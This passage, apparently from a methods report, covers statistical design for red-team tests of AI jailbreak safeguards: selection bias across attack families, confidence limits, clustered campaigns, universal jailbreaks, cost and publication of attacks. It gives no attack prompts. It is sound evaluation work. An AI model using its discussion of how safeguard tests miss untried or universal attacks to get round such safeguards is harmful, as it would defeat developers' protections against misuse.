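Attackers use whichever attack family works best, so testers want to report the most successful one. If they pick it from the test results, luck will make it look more successful than it is. Suppose the 600 campaigns against the full stack use ten attack families, with 60 campaigns each, and every family has a true success rate of 1%. There is a 20% chance that at least one family succeeds three or more times, an apparent rate of at least 5%.

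Exaggerating an attack's success against the full stack makes the developer's claim harder to support, which may be an acceptable error. The same exaggeration against the undefended model raises the baseline and makes the safeguards look more effective. The teams can avoid this by using the practice behaviours to choose their attacks. The testers can also report Union Coverage, which Maple and colleagues proposed, using the same number of attacks in each arm.

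Upper limits need a correction too. If ten families each fail in 300 separate trials, each has an upper limit of 1%, but each limit has a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% confident that all ten limits hold, the testers can calculate each at 99.5% confidence, which raises it to 1.75%.

Repeating a comparison and reporting the most favourable run causes the same kind of error. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that picking the smallest of three *p*-values makes a false alarm almost three times as likely, so they combine their three runs into one test.

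### Attacks that nobody tried

All of these intervals account only for sampling error, not for attacks that nobody tried. Kaur makes the general point that no number of failures from one set of attacks limits the success rate of another set, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. If one untested technique works on every behaviour, the true success rate for someone who knows it is 100%, even if the interval's upper bound is 1.96%.

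The campaigns in the test aren't fully independent, either, because a team that finds a jailbreak will use it on all 100 of its behaviours. Even a correlation of 0.01 between a team's campaigns would make 600 of them only as informative as about 300 independent ones. The one-sided limit for the full stack would then rise from 1.96% to roughly 2.6%, and the invented claim would no longer pass. Using more teams with fewer behaviours each would reduce the problem, but the teams would spend more hours in total learning how the defence works.

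The number of teams matters even more for universal jailbreaks, because the 600 campaigns in each arm come from only six teams searching independently for a new idea. If none of the six finds a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar teams that would find one is 39%, because (1 − 0.39)^6 is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 29 teams, all of which fail to find one.

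A team's failure to break a stack is also little evidence that the stack is adequate if the team would have failed against an inadequate one. Kaur compares the chance that a team breaks an inadequate stack with the chance that it breaks an adequate one. If these chances are 90% and 10%, one failure multiplies the odds that the stack is adequate by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because the team breaks nearly everything and its rare failures are mostly luck. Testers can estimate the first chance from a stack with a known weakness. The second is harder to estimate because nobody has a stack known to be adequate.

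One way to narrow the gap between the attacks tried and the attacks that are possible is to plot success rate against query budget. The testers already have the number of queries before each success, and they can extend some campaigns from 100 queries to 1,000. If the full stack's rate rises from 1% to 3.5%, the claim holds only for attackers who stop early. If the rate stays flat, the result is reassuring only about the attack methods tested.

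The developer can also bring in fresh teams after the main test. Some teams work without their predecessors' notes, and their results show how much the outcome depends on who attacks. Others get the notes, much as an attacker could build on a published partial jailbreak. If several fresh teams find nothing new, any remaining attacks are probably hard to find with present skills and tools. That could change within months, so the developer should publish an expiry date with the result.

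### How the design compares with published guidance

Official guidance covers much of this design, but in separate documents. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against which attackers.
2. Describe the safeguards that the deployed system will use.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with the help of third parties.
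4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The institute accepts evidence from red-teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks, on single components or on all the safeguards together. The five steps don't set a sample size or require a comparison with the safeguards switched off. They suit a developer that must show its system is safe enough, which the invented test doesn't establish. Cutting the jailbreak success rate from 40% to 1% might not be enough for a very dangerous capability and might be unnecessary for a harmless one. Unlike the invented test, the steps also cover measures that keep attackers from getting access at all.

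Most of the statistical guidance is about tests of ability. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to define what they are measuring, check that they have enough test items and compare automated grades with human ones. The document, written for nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. NIST's statistical report analyses benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, in which the questions don't change in response to the system.

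Miller recommends clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and a power calculation before the test, and all three apply to jailbreaks. But his standard errors rely on large samples, and Bowyer and colleagues show that even the clustered version understates uncertainty in small ones. The alternatives they propose are better suited to an arm with six successes. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles clusters, pairs and multiple comparisons.

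Kaur's reporting template comes closest to the design described here. It includes the unit of counting, exact counts, the correlation within clusters, the smallest detectable effect and results on held-out attack families. Few developers could fill it in from what they now publish. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to correct for clustering.

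### Cost, secrecy and publication

The six arms require 3,600 campaigns and up to 360,000 queries. Preparation takes 1,440 hours, or 40 hours for each team in each arm. For comparison, participants in Anthropic's bounty spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its production system. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, preparation costs $216,000, before computing, grading and writing 600 behaviours. Few universities or non-profits can afford this, though a company that trains leading models can.

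For some subjects, writing enough questions is a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic's tests on weapons used eight or ten questions, and probably no one could write 600 that are realistic, clearly different and safe to share with six teams. A test with ten questions can measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, but ten are too few to estimate the success rate for the whole subject precisely.

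The test also requires the developer to explain its layers to the testers and provide versions with each one switched off, which could help a thief or a competitor. The testers have to keep the behaviours and attacks secret from the developer until it has frozen the system. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold such test sets under controlled access. NIST has begun a similar programme for other AI abilities, using unseen test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

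Publishing successful attacks would help other researchers check the result, but criminals could also use them. Most readers need only the plan, the number of successes by arm, team, budget and severity, and the false refusal rates. The testers can give the attacks to the developer and an independent body. To prove that they didn't later change the plan or the behaviours, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files containing them before the test. Nobody can reconstruct the files from the fingerprint, but anyone who later gets access to the files can check that they match it.

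Once the developer has seen the attacks, they are no longer held out. The plan should therefore require in advance that a repaired stack be tested on new behaviours and by at least some new teams.

### What a smaller test can support

A developer with less money can drop the four arms that separate the layers' effects and attack only the undefended model and the full stack. If attacks succeed on 60 of 150 behaviours against the undefended model and 3 of 150 against the full stack, the Wilson intervals for the success rates are 32.5% to 48.0% and 0.7% to 5.7%. The smallest reduction these intervals allow, from 32.5% to 5.7%, is still 82%. The developer could then say that the stack stops most of these attacks, but not that success is under 2% or that every layer is useful.

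The same test could support the 2% limit only if no jailbreak succeeded against the full stack. Even then, it would need at least 149 independent trials. A stack with a true success rate of 0.5% would get through 149 trials without a successful jailbreak less than half the time.

One expert team with a week and no baseline can still disprove the claim. A jailbreak that works on most behaviours, and works again when the testers repeat it, shows that success is not under 2% for anyone who has it. If the team fails, the developer can report the hours spent, the tools used and the lack of a successful jailbreak, but not a success rate. Running a fixed set of known attacks takes even less work and suits a narrower purpose, such as checking after each update that old jailbreaks remain blocked.

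Even the full design has too few trials to establish a very low success rate. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials succeed, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no successes. Kaur argues that at that point, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other evidence, or on attackers who are much better at telling a weak system from a strong one.
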